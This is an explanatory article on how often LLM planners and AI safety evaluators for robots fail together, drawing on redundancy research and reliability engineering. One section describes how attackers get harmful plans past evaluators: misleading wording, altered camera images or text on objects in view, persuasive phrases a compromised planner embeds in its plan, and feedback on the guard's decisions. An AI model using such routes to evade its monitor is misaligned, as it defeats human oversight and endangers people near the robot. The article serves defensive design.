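The last column favours RuleGraph because the other systems can only accept or refuse a whole instruction, and refusing a mixed instruction counted as a failure even though nothing dangerous happened. RuleGraph also completed all 40 instructions in a separate test of harmless instructions, so it didn't get its zeros by refusing everything. But about a hundred trials are too few to rule out a small failure rate, as was also true for SafeGate.

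Every harmful plan that passed RoboGuard got through because of a wrong formula. In one case, an instruction called for leaving an oven on with its door open. RoboGuard's language model should have forbidden switching the oven on, but it wrote `G(!switchoff(oven))`, which forbids switching it off. The software then enforced this formula correctly and approved the plan.

SafePlan has a similar problem despite its four stages. Its later stages check the program against conditions derived from the request. If the first stage accepts a harmful request, the harmful outcome can become one of those conditions, and the final check then confirms that the program achieves it. Several evaluators in a row add little protection if only the first one checks whether the goal is safe.

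It's unclear how much hiding the explanation contributed to RuleGraph's results, because Taheri and colleagues didn't test the system with the explanation included. When they replaced the separate plans for each rule with a single planning stage, harmful plans rose from 0% to only 2.1%, so most of the protection came from the other parts of the system. Those parts all ran on GPT-4o, so a hazard that it doesn't recognise could still get past every stage.

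### Attacks that reach the planner and the evaluator

Some of these tests involve deliberate attacks. A designer can hope that accidental faults will rarely make two components fail on the same plan, but an attacker looks for plans on which both fail.

PROTEA assumes that an attacker may have compromised the planner but that the evaluator is trustworthy. This is reasonable if the attack affects only the planner, for example by tampering with its training, because a separate evaluator then has a good chance of catching the harmful plan. The assumption is weaker if the evaluator is a copy of the same model, because it may have been tampered with in the same way.

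Manipulated input is a more general problem. If the evaluator reads the user's instruction, wording that misleads the planner may mislead the evaluator too. The planner and evaluator may also both rely on a camera image or map that someone has altered, and text on an object in view can end up in both prompts. Hariharan and colleagues also cite research in which short, generic phrases raised the scores that AI judges gave, so a compromised planner might influence the evaluator through the plan itself.

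The designer can limit these shared inputs. RoboGuard and RuleGraph both generate their safety rules without the user's instruction, and RuleGraph also withholds the planner's explanation. Software can reduce the plan to a fixed list of permitted actions and objects before the evaluator receives it, which leaves little room for persuasive text. But an evaluator without the instruction can't check whether the plan does what the user asked. One solution is two evaluators, one that compares the plan with the instruction and another that checks only for harm. Neither can detect an altered scene without a separate source of information, such as another sensor.

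Attackers also do better when they know how a guard reaches its decisions. Taheri and colleagues repeated the test with the 70 harmful instructions but gave the attacking program feedback on each system's internal decisions. The rate of harmful plans rose from 5.7% to 10.0% for RoboGuard and from 2.9% to 8.6% for SafePlan. It stayed at 0% for RuleGraph, although a more persistent attacker might still get a harmful plan past it.

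### One strong evaluator or several weaker ones

A designer with a fixed budget can buy one strong evaluator or several weaker, different ones. For example, suppose every evaluator wrongly rejects 10% of safe plans. The strong one misses 10% of faulty plans, while three weaker ones each miss 25%. If the designer uses the weaker ones, all three must approve a plan.

If the three weaker evaluators fail independently, together they miss only 1.6% of faulty plans but reject 27% of safe ones. If each still misses 25% of faulty plans, but all three miss the same 10% for a shared reason and their other misses are independent, together they miss 10.4%. That is slightly more than the strong evaluator misses, and they may still reject far more safe plans than it does.

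The experimental results are mixed. The three AI judges that labelled PlanGuard's training data did better together than separately. On a sample of about 137 plans that experts had also judged, their majority verdict had an F1 score of 95.7%, while the individual judges scored between 89.9% and 91.7%. However, the judges' prompts included a safety precaution written along with each task, a hint that an evaluator wouldn't normally have.

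*HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared votes among three different small models with votes among three copies of one small model. The models judged text answers from five chatbots, not robot plans. Diversity helped in one case, where two of the three different models flagged a harmful story that all three copies approved. But the different models missed fewer harmful answers than the copies for only two of the chatbots, and for those two they also raised more false alarms. For the other three, they missed more. Using different models mostly made the vote stricter or more lenient, rather than reducing both kinds of error.

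The typical trio of different models missed between 32% and 78% of harmful answers, depending on the chatbot. The researchers therefore recommend HeteroGuard for sorting answers by risk, not as a complete safeguard. The test can't show whether three small models match a strong one, because a much larger language model supplied the verdicts counted as correct.

HeteroGuard also has two features that a robot designer shouldn't copy. It counts an unreadable verdict as "safe", and its majority vote lets two approvals overrule an objection. Both reduce false alarms, but near high voltage an unreadable verdict or a single objection should stop the plan, at least until someone has reviewed it.

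Adding more language models soon brings little improvement. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that, on a language task, nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent ones. A designer who already has two or three AI evaluators would probably gain more from a different kind of check, such as a rule-based evaluator or a voltage probe, than from another language model.

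## Measuring whether planners and evaluators fail together

To measure how often two components fail together, a designer can give them the same tasks and count the tasks on which both fail. If the failures are independent, this count should be close to the number expected by chance. The best-known experiment of this kind, from the 1980s, tested programs written by people.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

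N-version programming rests on the idea that people who work separately will make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the resulting programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

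Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million further random cases and compared the outputs with those of a 28th, heavily tested program. The 27 programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If they had failed independently, at least two programs would have failed together in about 126 cases. Instead, this happened in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed at once. The excess was 100.5 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

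Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than this total suggests. One program from Virginia failed 323 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, they would be expected to share 0.3 failures, but the Irvine program failed on all 323 cases where the Virginia program failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson attribute these to gaps in the programmers' knowledge, not to the specification. For example, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. But this shared fault made two or more programs fail together in only eight of the million cases. Other programs failed together because of faults that looked unrelated. Measuring how often programs fail together therefore requires counting their joint failures,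 not just comparing their faults.

Majority voting among three programs still cut the average failure rate to 0.004% of cases, about a seventeenth of the rate for one program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001%.

### The critics and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote and answer these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

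Critics mainly objected that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise, without the strict development process that N-version programming requires. Knight and Leveson reply that they separated the programmers as the critics had in their own work, and that some were 3,000 miles apart. The critics also considered the testing inadequate, but the programs were more reliable than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates are available.

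Critics also objected that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. According to Knight and Leveson, it was short because it covered only what the program had to do. The critics' 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which probably made their programs more alike.

In their own experiment, the critics had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson point out that this didn't test whether failures were independent. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs, run by a team that included one of the critics, did test independence and also rejected it.

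The objection that matters most for robots came from Mark Joseph, one of the former students. He argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if the programs make similar errors, because otherwise no wrong answer gets a majority. Knight and Leveson reply that a system also fails if it gives no answer when one is needed. That is true of an aircraft in flight, but a battery robot with three different faulty plans can usually stop. A robot designer should therefore count how often planners fail on the same task and, separately, how often they produce the same faulty plan.

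Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this problem, so predictions that assume it may be too optimistic. They didn't claim that N-version programming was useless.

### The co-failure test

Suppose planners P and Q each attempt the same 200 tasks and each fail on 20, with these results:

| | Q fails | Q succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P fails | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| P succeeds | 11 | 169 | 180 |
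| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

To find out what chance predicts, imagine scattering Q's 20 failures at random over the 200 tasks. One task in ten is a failure for P, so on average two of Q's failures land on those tasks. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, use a formula that compares this prediction with the observed count. If P fails F₁ tasks out of T, Q fails F₂, and both fail O, then

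> E = F₁F₂ / T
>
> Var = F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1))
>
> Z = (O − E) / √Var

E is the expected number of shared failures, and √Var is the typical variation around it. Here E is 2, √Var is about 1.28, and Z is (9 − 2)/1.28, or about 5.5. A Z near zero would suggest independence, and a negative Z would mean the planners tend to fail on different tasks.

Z can be inaccurate when the counts are small. On a normal curve, a Z of 5.5 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 50 million, but the exact probability of nine or more shared failures here is about 1 in 76,000. Fisher's exact test, which most statistics software includes, gives the exact probability.

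Z also grows with the number of tasks. If the designer doubled every number in the table, Z would rise to 7.8 even though the planners would be no more alike. Dividing Z by √(T − 1) removes this effect and gives the ordinary correlation coefficient, which is 0.39 for both the original and the doubled table.

The simplest numbers are probably the most useful to a designer. Q fails on 10% of all tasks but on 45% of the tasks that P fails. Both fail on 4.5% of tasks, but if their failures were independent, both would fail on only 1%. The difference of 3.5 percentage points is the covariance of the failures.

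### Separating out difficult tasks

A high Z doesn't necessarily mean that two planners have the same blind spots. Suppose 40 of the 200 tasks involve badly damaged packs, and each planner fails on 18 of these and only 2 of the others:

| Tasks | Number | Failures per planner | Shared failures expected | Shared failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged packs | 40 | 18 | 8.1 | 9 |
| Other packs | 160 | 2 | 0.025 | 0 |
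| All tasks, tested as one group | 200 | 20 | 2 | 9 |

Within each group, the planners fail together about as often as chance predicts. They fail together more often overall because damaged packs are hard for both. To test this, the designer adds up the two groups' expected counts and variances before calculating Z, which falls from 5.5 to about 0.5.

Knight and Leveson note that the reason programs fail together doesn't matter in operation. It does affect what the designer should do. If the planners share a blind spot, replacing one of them may help. If damaged packs are hard for every planner, adding a sensor or sending those packs to a person would be better. The overlap in their failures will change if the robot later receives more damaged packs than the test contained.

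The designer should group the tasks by difficulty before the test, using features such as visible damage or the number of parts. Grouping them by the planners' failures would hide the overlap that the test is meant to find.

Some cases can be much harder to check than others. In *As Expected?* (2026), a language model checked whether the result of each action matched what the planner had expected. It was right in 87% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found 38 questions in one language test that all 32 AI judges got wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, the expected number would be far below one. According to the paper, differences in difficulty could also cause errors to cluster in this way.

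In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) separate random variation from consistent error in answers to numerical questions. They collected 2.5 million estimates from 15 models. One model's repeated answers to the same question varied independently, but around a wrong value. Averaging 30 answers would have reduced the error by 74–79% if they had been centred on the right value, but the median reduction was only 1.7%. Generating more plans with the same planner may help just as little.

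### Code written by language models

Nogueira and colleagues revisited Knight and Leveson's question using language models. They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages, with three prompting styles: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and style. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests and ran the rest on about ten ordinary inputs and 21 edge cases per problem, such as the largest permitted input and unusual structures.

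On ordinary inputs, the average Z was 2.04, and about 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, the average Z rose to 3.39 and the share of such pairs rose to about 72%. Z rose partly because there were more edge-case tests. The averages convert to correlations of roughly 0.7 for ordinary inputs and just under 0.8 for edge cases, both of which are strong.

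A majority vote raised average reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. A program or vote counted as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. To judge these gains, Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much voting would have helped if the same programs had failed independently. Five programs achieved 0.44 of that gain, which implies that independence would have brought reliability to about 0.95. The fraction depended on what the five programs had in common:

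| The five programs | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| All from the same model | 0.24 |
| All in the same programming language | 0.37 |
| All from the same prompting style | 0.42 |
| From at least two models, languages or prompting styles | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most, while changing the prompt hardly helped. Designers who run one model under several prompts therefore have little reason to treat the results as independent.

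Five programs from the same model still reached a higher reliability, 0.94, than five from mixed models, because more of the good models' programs survived the initial tests and they therefore made up more of the same-model groups. The share of the possible gain is a fairer comparison because it accounts for each program's quality. But quality matters when choosing a system. The best pair of models reached 0.97 in three-way votes, while the better of the two reached 0.98 by itself.

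The researchers also examined about 650 faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most shared the basic fault of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Different failures can therefore come from one misunderstanding, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

These results concern code, not robot plans. Each contest problem had one correct behaviour and a clear specification, which Nogueira and colleagues consider the best case for independence. A robot's planners and evaluators may also share a camera and an incomplete set of rules, which could make them fail together. But the study compared only language models, and a classical planner or a voltage probe might fail quite differently. Most of the models were small or are now old, so current ones may have different failure rates.

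### When two models give the same wrong answer

Shared failures are most dangerous in a vote when the faulty plans match, because two matching faulty plans can outvote a safe one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions when both were wrong. For 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

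Models agreed more on wrong answers if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. Accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers than inaccurate ones did, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. A designer who picks two highly accurate models from different companies may therefore get less diversity than expected.

Random choice is a low baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this by checking how often other models choose the same wrong option. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) instead shuffles each model's wrong answers between questions, which preserves any tendency to pick a particular option. It still found that models from different companies shared some confident errors, but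 on only 46 questions.

Newer studies disagree about which models are most alike. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear sign that models from the same family made more similar errors. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less correlated with those of other models, apparently because stronger models avoided simple mistakes that weaker models shared.

That result doesn't necessarily contradict Kim and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues counted how often two programs failed the same test, whatever their outputs. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Strong models could fail together less often but choose the same answer more often when they do fail together. That would be good for a system that stops whenever planners disagree, because most of its planners' failures would cause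 a disagreement. But when both planners failed, they could agree on a faulty plan.

Choosing the most accurate models therefore doesn't always give the best combination. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that this choice is optimal if the models' errors are independent, but not in general if they are correlated.

### Adapting the test to evaluators

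An evaluator can miss a fault only if the plan contains one, so to compare two evaluators, the designer should apply the same formula to faulty plans only. T becomes the number of faulty plans, F₁ and F₂ become the numbers of those plans that the first and second evaluators approve, and O becomes the number that both approve.

Including safe plans in T makes shared failures look more excessive than they are. Suppose there are 100 faulty plans and 900 safe ones, and two independent evaluators each miss 20 of the faulty plans. They both miss 4 of the same plans, which is the number expected by chance (20 × 20/100). If T is wrongly set to 1,000, the expected number falls to 0.4, and the evaluators appear to fail together ten times as often as chance would predict.

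A planner and an evaluator need a different comparison, because the evaluator can miss a fault only after the planner has made one. The question is whether the evaluator misses more faults in plans from its own model than in plans from other models. Suppose models A and B both serve in each role, with these miss rates:

| | Faulty plans from A | Faulty plans from B |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 40% | 20% |
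| Evaluator B | 30% | 30% |

Evaluator A misses twice as many of its own model's faults as of model B's. But model A's faults may also be harder to spot, since evaluator B does no better on them than on its own model's. Averaging over the whole grid cancels out such differences. The models miss 35% of their own faults and 25% of each other's, so sharing a model adds about 10 percentage points to the miss rate.

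*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a full grid of this kind. Six small models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had produced them. After adjusting for how lenient each evaluator was and how convincing each model's errors were, all six models' odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when it was their own, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5. At those ratios, an evaluator that misses 20% of other models' faults would miss 37% to 68% of its own.

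Each model also answered the question again without seeing the original answer. In 79% of cases where the first answer was wrong, the second was the same or compatible with it. A planner that solves a task again from the beginning is therefore not an independent check on its first attempt.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in 37 models tested on mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Checking answers from another model family was generally more useful than checking answers from the same model or family. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly fewer from other families.

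However, an evaluator isn't always worst at checking its own work. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult mathematics, both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions. Every evaluator tested missed a larger share of errors when the solutions came from stronger models. Upgrading only the planner could therefore raise the evaluator's miss rate, even as the planner makes fewer errors.

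### How many tests are enough

Joint failures of good components are rare, so a test needs many tasks to find them. If two evaluators each independently miss 5% of faulty plans, a test with 2,000 faulty plans will contain only about five shared misses. A test with 100 faulty plans will probably contain none, and finding none is only weak evidence that the evaluators are independent.

Running the same task repeatedly doesn't solve this problem. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read the hazard warnings for nine chemicals from saved web pages, ten times per chemical. On the seven chemicals with several warnings, one model failed in 7 of 69 runs and another in 30 of 70. If their failures were independent, both would be expected to fail in about three runs, but they never both failed in the same run.

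The lack of overlap between the two models' failures is only weak evidence that they fail on different tasks. All of the first model's failures came from one of the seven chemicals, and all of the other's came from three others, so the comparison effectively had seven tasks, not 70. If those chemicals were chosen at random, there would be a 57% chance of no overlap.

Using the same settings for different tasks can also link their results. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that a model's errors on different questions tended to occur together when a whole run used the same random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. A designer should vary both during testing, so that one unlucky choice doesn't affect every task.

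The test should include the software that combines the results. The three-model vote failed only once, when a server error removed one model's answer. The system then required the remaining two to agree, so it dropped a hazard warning that only one of them gave.

### The missing measurements on robot plans

No published study appears to have measured how often planners or evaluators fail together on robot task plans. The closest evidence is from Grigorev and colleagues, who had five small language models write plans for 71 instructions and found that all five made the same three types of error. This doesn't show whether the models made these errors on the same instructions, which is what matters for redundancy.

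Retrying with the same model may not help. *SafeInferCom* (2026) uses a formal checker to correct robot plans as a model writes them, but the model sometimes repeated an error despite the checker's feedback. For example, it kept trying to move a block before clearing the block on top of it.

Researchers could fill part of this gap without building anything new. If Erdogan and colleagues kept every plan and verdict from their battery-disassembly system, they could count how often all the sampled plans contained the same dangerous fault and how often the evaluator approved a plan with that fault.

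### Shared causes to look for

A co-failure test can show that two components fail together, but not why. To find the reason, a designer can list everything that the components share, then change one item at a time and repeat the test. These are the main candidates, with examples from the two-armed battery robot:

| Shared cause | How it could leave the service plug in | How to check |
|---|---|---|
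| Training data | The models learned mostly from manuals for packs with a different kind of plug | Test unusual packs, and compare the models with a human expert |
| Base model | The planner and evaluator run on one model that mistakes the plug for part of the casing | Replace one of the models |
| Prompt | Both prompts contain an example in which the circuit is already dead | Have another person write one of the prompts from scratch |
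| Specification | No rule requires the plug to come out | Judge the test plans by the manufacturer's instructions instead |
| Camera | The object detector labels the busbar as a bracket | Change labels in the scene description on purpose, and count the approvals |
| World model | The rules and the simulator both assume that opening the lid breaks the circuit | Compare their predictions with voltage measurements on a real pack |

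The standard co-failure test can hide the last three causes. If the designer uses the specification to decide which test plans are faulty, a plan that breaks a missing rule counts as safe, and every evaluator that approves it appears to be right. A test that supplies a correct scene description can't show what happens when the camera is wrong. The correct verdicts should come from a source that none of the components use.

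Using a different kind of AI model doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised judges on grading tasks. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised judge's confident errors. Possible reasons include shared training data, unclear grading conventions and overly literal reading, but the data weren't enough to tell which applied.

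*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a way to use a list of shared causes before running any tests. The designer notes which evaluators each cause could mislead, then finds the smallest number of causes that together could mislead enough evaluators to get a plan approved. If three evaluators must all approve and all three rely on one camera, that number is one. If one of them instead uses a voltage probe that shares nothing with the camera, the number rises to two.

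He and Yu prove that adding evaluators can't increase this number if the required number of approvals stays the same. To increase it, the designer has to replace a shared source or require more approvals. The number doesn't measure how likely each cause is, and it can be too high if the designer forgets a cause. For example, if the camera and the probe share a power supply and both report "nothing detected" when the voltage drops, the true number is still one.

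## Calculating how much a second channel reduces the risk

Suppose a planner writes a faulty plan on 5% of tasks, and an evaluator misses 10% of the faulty plans in a general test set. Multiplying the two rates predicts that 5 faulty plans will reach the robot in every 1,000 tasks. But the general test set contains other planners' mistakes. If the evaluator misses 40% of this planner's faulty plans, perhaps because both run on the same model, 20 will reach the robot.

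### Which miss rate to multiply

There is nothing wrong with multiplying, as long as the second number is the right one. The general rule is

> P(faulty and approved) = P(faulty) × P(approved | faulty)

where the bar means "given that". The rule holds whether or not the planner's and evaluator's failures are related. But the second factor depends on the planner, since an evaluator that catches every garbled coordinate but few missing steps will do badly with one that mostly leaves steps out.

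A second evaluator adds a third factor, which is its miss rate on faulty plans that the first evaluator has approved. Suppose it also misses 40% of this planner's faulty plans. If its misses are independent of the first evaluator's, 5% × 40% × 40% = 0.8% of tasks end with a dangerous plan. If it misses 80% of the faulty plans that the first evaluator approved, the figure is 1.6%, so the second evaluator removes only a fifth of the remaining risk. This miss rate is hard to measure because only about 20 in 1,000 tasks produce a faulty plan that the first evaluator approves.

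### Difficult tasks and the covariance

Reliability engineers call each redundant component a channel. A channel's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen task. In the simplest arrangement, either of two channels can make the system safe, so the system fails only if both fail on the same task. Two evaluators that can each veto a plan work this way.

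In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee published a model that explains why such channels tend to fail together even when their builders never communicate. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe it in terms of a task's difficulty. Imagine that a great many teams build a channel from the same requirements. The difficulty of a task x, written θ(x), is the share of these channels that would fail on it. Two separate teams' channels both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all tasks, this gives

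> P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average difficulty, so the first term is the probability that both channels would fail if their failures were independent. Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty differs between tasks, and it is positive unless every task is equally hard. When one channel fails, the task is probably a hard one, so the other channel is more likely to fail too.

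Assuming that two programs fail independently can greatly understate how often they fail together. In a small example from Littlewood and colleagues, each program fails 0.58% of the time on average. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but the model gives 0.37%, about 110 times as often.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to channels built by different methods, so that a task can be hard for one and easy for the other:

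> P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the same tasks tend to be hard for both channels, and negative if the tasks that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose half of a robot's battery packs are damaged and half are of an unfamiliar make. Channel A fails on 9% of the damaged packs and 1% of the unfamiliar ones. Here are three possible partners, each of which also fails on 5% of packs overall:

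| Channel B's failures | Covariance (percentage points) | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 9% of damaged packs, 1% of unfamiliar ones | +0.16 | 0.41% |
| 5% of each | 0 | 0.25% |
| 1% of damaged packs, 9% of unfamiliar ones | −0.16 | 0.09% |

Diversity therefore helps most when the second channel is weak on different cases from the first. A voltage probe works about as well on a dented busbar as on a clean one, so combining it with a camera-based evaluator should give a covariance near zero. Two language models that both struggle with damaged packs will be closer to the first row.

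Negative covariance is possible but hard to count on. Littlewood and colleagues report that it was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but they consider that experiment rather contrived. They see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real system.

A different channel can also be a worse choice than a second one like A. If channel B failed on 20% of both kinds of pack, the covariance would be zero, but A and B would both fail on 1% of tasks. Two channels like A would both fail on only 0.41%, even though their failures are correlated.

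These models describe averages over all the channels that teams might have built. The same equation holds for two existing channels if their actual failures replace the difficulties. The co-failure test estimates the covariance in that case.

### Voting among three planners

If three planners fail independently, each on a fraction p = 5% of tasks, at least two of them fail on 3p² − 2p³ = 0.7% of tasks. If a tenth of each planner's failures are instead common-cause failures, in which all three fail together for a shared reason such as a mislabelled part, these occur on 0.5% of tasks. The remaining independent failures, at about 4.5% per planner, cause at least two planners to fail on another 0.6% of tasks, for a total of about 1.1%.

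The shared tenth matters more as the planners improve:

| Each planner fails on | At least two fail, if independent | At least two fail, if a tenth of failures are common-cause |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of tasks | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 1% of tasks | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 0.1% of tasks | 0.0003% | 0.01% |

In the last row, the common cause makes the result more than 30 times worse. (All these figures are upper limits on how often a faulty plan wins the vote, because two faulty plans may differ.)

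Two-out-of-three voting can do worse than a single planner. Suppose each pair of planners X, Y and Z fails together on a different 2.5% of tasks, and there are no other failures. Each planner then fails on 5% of tasks, but the vote fails on 7.5%. With three identical copies of one planner, the vote would fail on 5%. This is an extreme case, but it shows why Littlewood and colleagues warn that diversity doesn't necessarily improve two-out-of-three systems. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best mix of methods for such systems.

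### The cost in rejected safe plans

If three evaluators each wrongly reject 5% of safe plans independently, requiring all three to approve costs the robot 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, of its safe plans. Requiring only two approvals reverses the problem. If each evaluator also misses 10% of faulty plans, independence gives:

| Rule | Faulty plans approved | Safe plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 10% | 5% |
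| All three must approve | 0.1% | 14% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 0.7% |

When all three evaluators must approve a plan, correlation between their errors reduces false rejections but increases false approvals. If the evaluators always make the same mistakes, the system rejects only 5% of safe plans but approves 10% of faulty ones. Surprisingly few false rejections after adding evaluators may therefore be a sign that the evaluators also miss many of the same faulty plans.

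### A channel simple enough to be perfect

The covariance is hard to estimate for good channels because they rarely fail together. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a method that avoids estimating it when one channel is very simple.

Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK, which has two systems for shutting down the reactor in an emergency. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it has no faults. Its original target was a pfd of 1 in 10,000, but the regulator accepted 1 in 1,000 after a study found that the risk would still be tolerable. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less. Either system can shut down the reactor by itself.

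Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the secondary system is simple enough for engineers to argue that its design contains no dangerous faults at all. They call such a channel perfect, meaning that it will never fail critically, however long it runs. Since nobody can be certain of this, they describe it by its probability of not being perfect (pnp). If channel A is the complex channel and channel B the possibly perfect one, then

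> system pfd ≤ pfd of A × pnp of B

The proof has four steps:

1. The system fails on a task only if A and B both fail on it.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. The chance that both fail is therefore no greater than the chance that A fails on this task and B is imperfect.
3. Whether B is imperfect was settled when its developers finished building it, and doesn't depend on which task comes next. With the two probabilities fixed, B's imperfection gives no information about whether A will fail on this task.
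4. The two events are therefore independent, and their probabilities multiply.

The third step doesn't work for two pfds, because a task that A fails on may well be hard for B too. Whether B contains any fault, by contrast, doesn't depend on the task.

The calculation is this simple because the proof makes a pessimistic assumption, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. If A has a pfd of 1 in 1,000 and B has a pnp of 1 in 100, the system's pfd is at most 1 in 100,000.

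A pnp of 1% means there is a 99% chance that the evaluator never misses a faulty plan, and a 1% chance that it misses some, or in the worst case all of them. It doesn't mean that the evaluator misses one faulty plan in a hundred. If a company installs the same evaluator in 1,000 robots, either all the robots have the fault or none do, so a pnp of 1% doesn't mean that ten of them have it.

### Uncertainty about the two numbers

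Nobody knows either probability exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about the two may be linked. If A fails in testing, the assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would also cast doubt on B.

This makes it unsafe to multiply two best guesses. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers understood the requirements and that they didn't. If they did, A's pfd is 0.1% and B's pnp is 1%. If they didn't, the figures are 1.9% and 19%. Multiplying the averages, 1% and 10%, gives 0.1%, but multiplying within each case and then averaging gives 0.18%.

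Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by moving every shared doubt into a separate number, C, the probability of a cause that affects both channels. They assume that the system certainly fails if such a cause exists, so the bound becomes

> C + (pfd of A × pnp of B)

For C they suggest 1 in 100,000, the lowest figure that UK nuclear guidance recommends claiming for common-cause failures. With the earlier values for A and B, the total is 2 in 100,000. The chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* repeats the calculation with a pnp ten times smaller, and the total falls only to 1.1 in 100,000. Further work on either channel would barely reduce this total, because C makes up most of it.

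Another method needs no assumption about how the assessor's beliefs about A and B are linked. It multiplies the two claimed bounds and adds the doubts about them. If an assessor is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that B's pnp is below 1 in 10,000, the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 1 in 100 million.

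But the remaining 15% can matter a great deal. In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) consider an assessor who is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that B's pnp is below 1 in 100. The chance of failure, averaged over everything the assessor considers possible, could still be about 5%, because the doubt might cover a case in which A always fails and B is imperfect. If the assessor is also certain that A's pfd is no more than 1 in 1,000 and B's pnp no more than 1 in 10, the bound drops to 1 in 100,000. Ruling out very bad values can therefore help more than making a stronger claim about the likely ones.

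Littlewood and Povyakalo also give a simple rule for assessors who can state an average and a standard deviation for each of the two numbers. The assessor adds one standard deviation to each average, then multiplies the results. The product is a safe upper limit, no matter how the assessor's beliefs about the two numbers are related.

### When the second channel acts unnecessarily

A second channel that can shut down a reactor can also shut it down unnecessarily. Littlewood and Rushby therefore assess missed dangers and false alarms separately, and weight each by how serious its consequences are. They apply this to what they call monitored architectures, in which a complex channel does the work and a simple monitor can raise an alarm. A planner with an evaluator has this structure. They suggest that a probability of non-perfection (pnp) of about 1 in 1,000 for missed dangers is enough to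 reduce the risk substantially. But if false alarms have serious consequences, the monitor may need a pnp as low as 1 in a million for false alarms.

One of their cases is American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. Monitoring software on the aircraft treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as impossible, and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The software reset the connection, and the cockpit displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor did what its designers specified, so proving that its code met the specification would not have prevented the failure.

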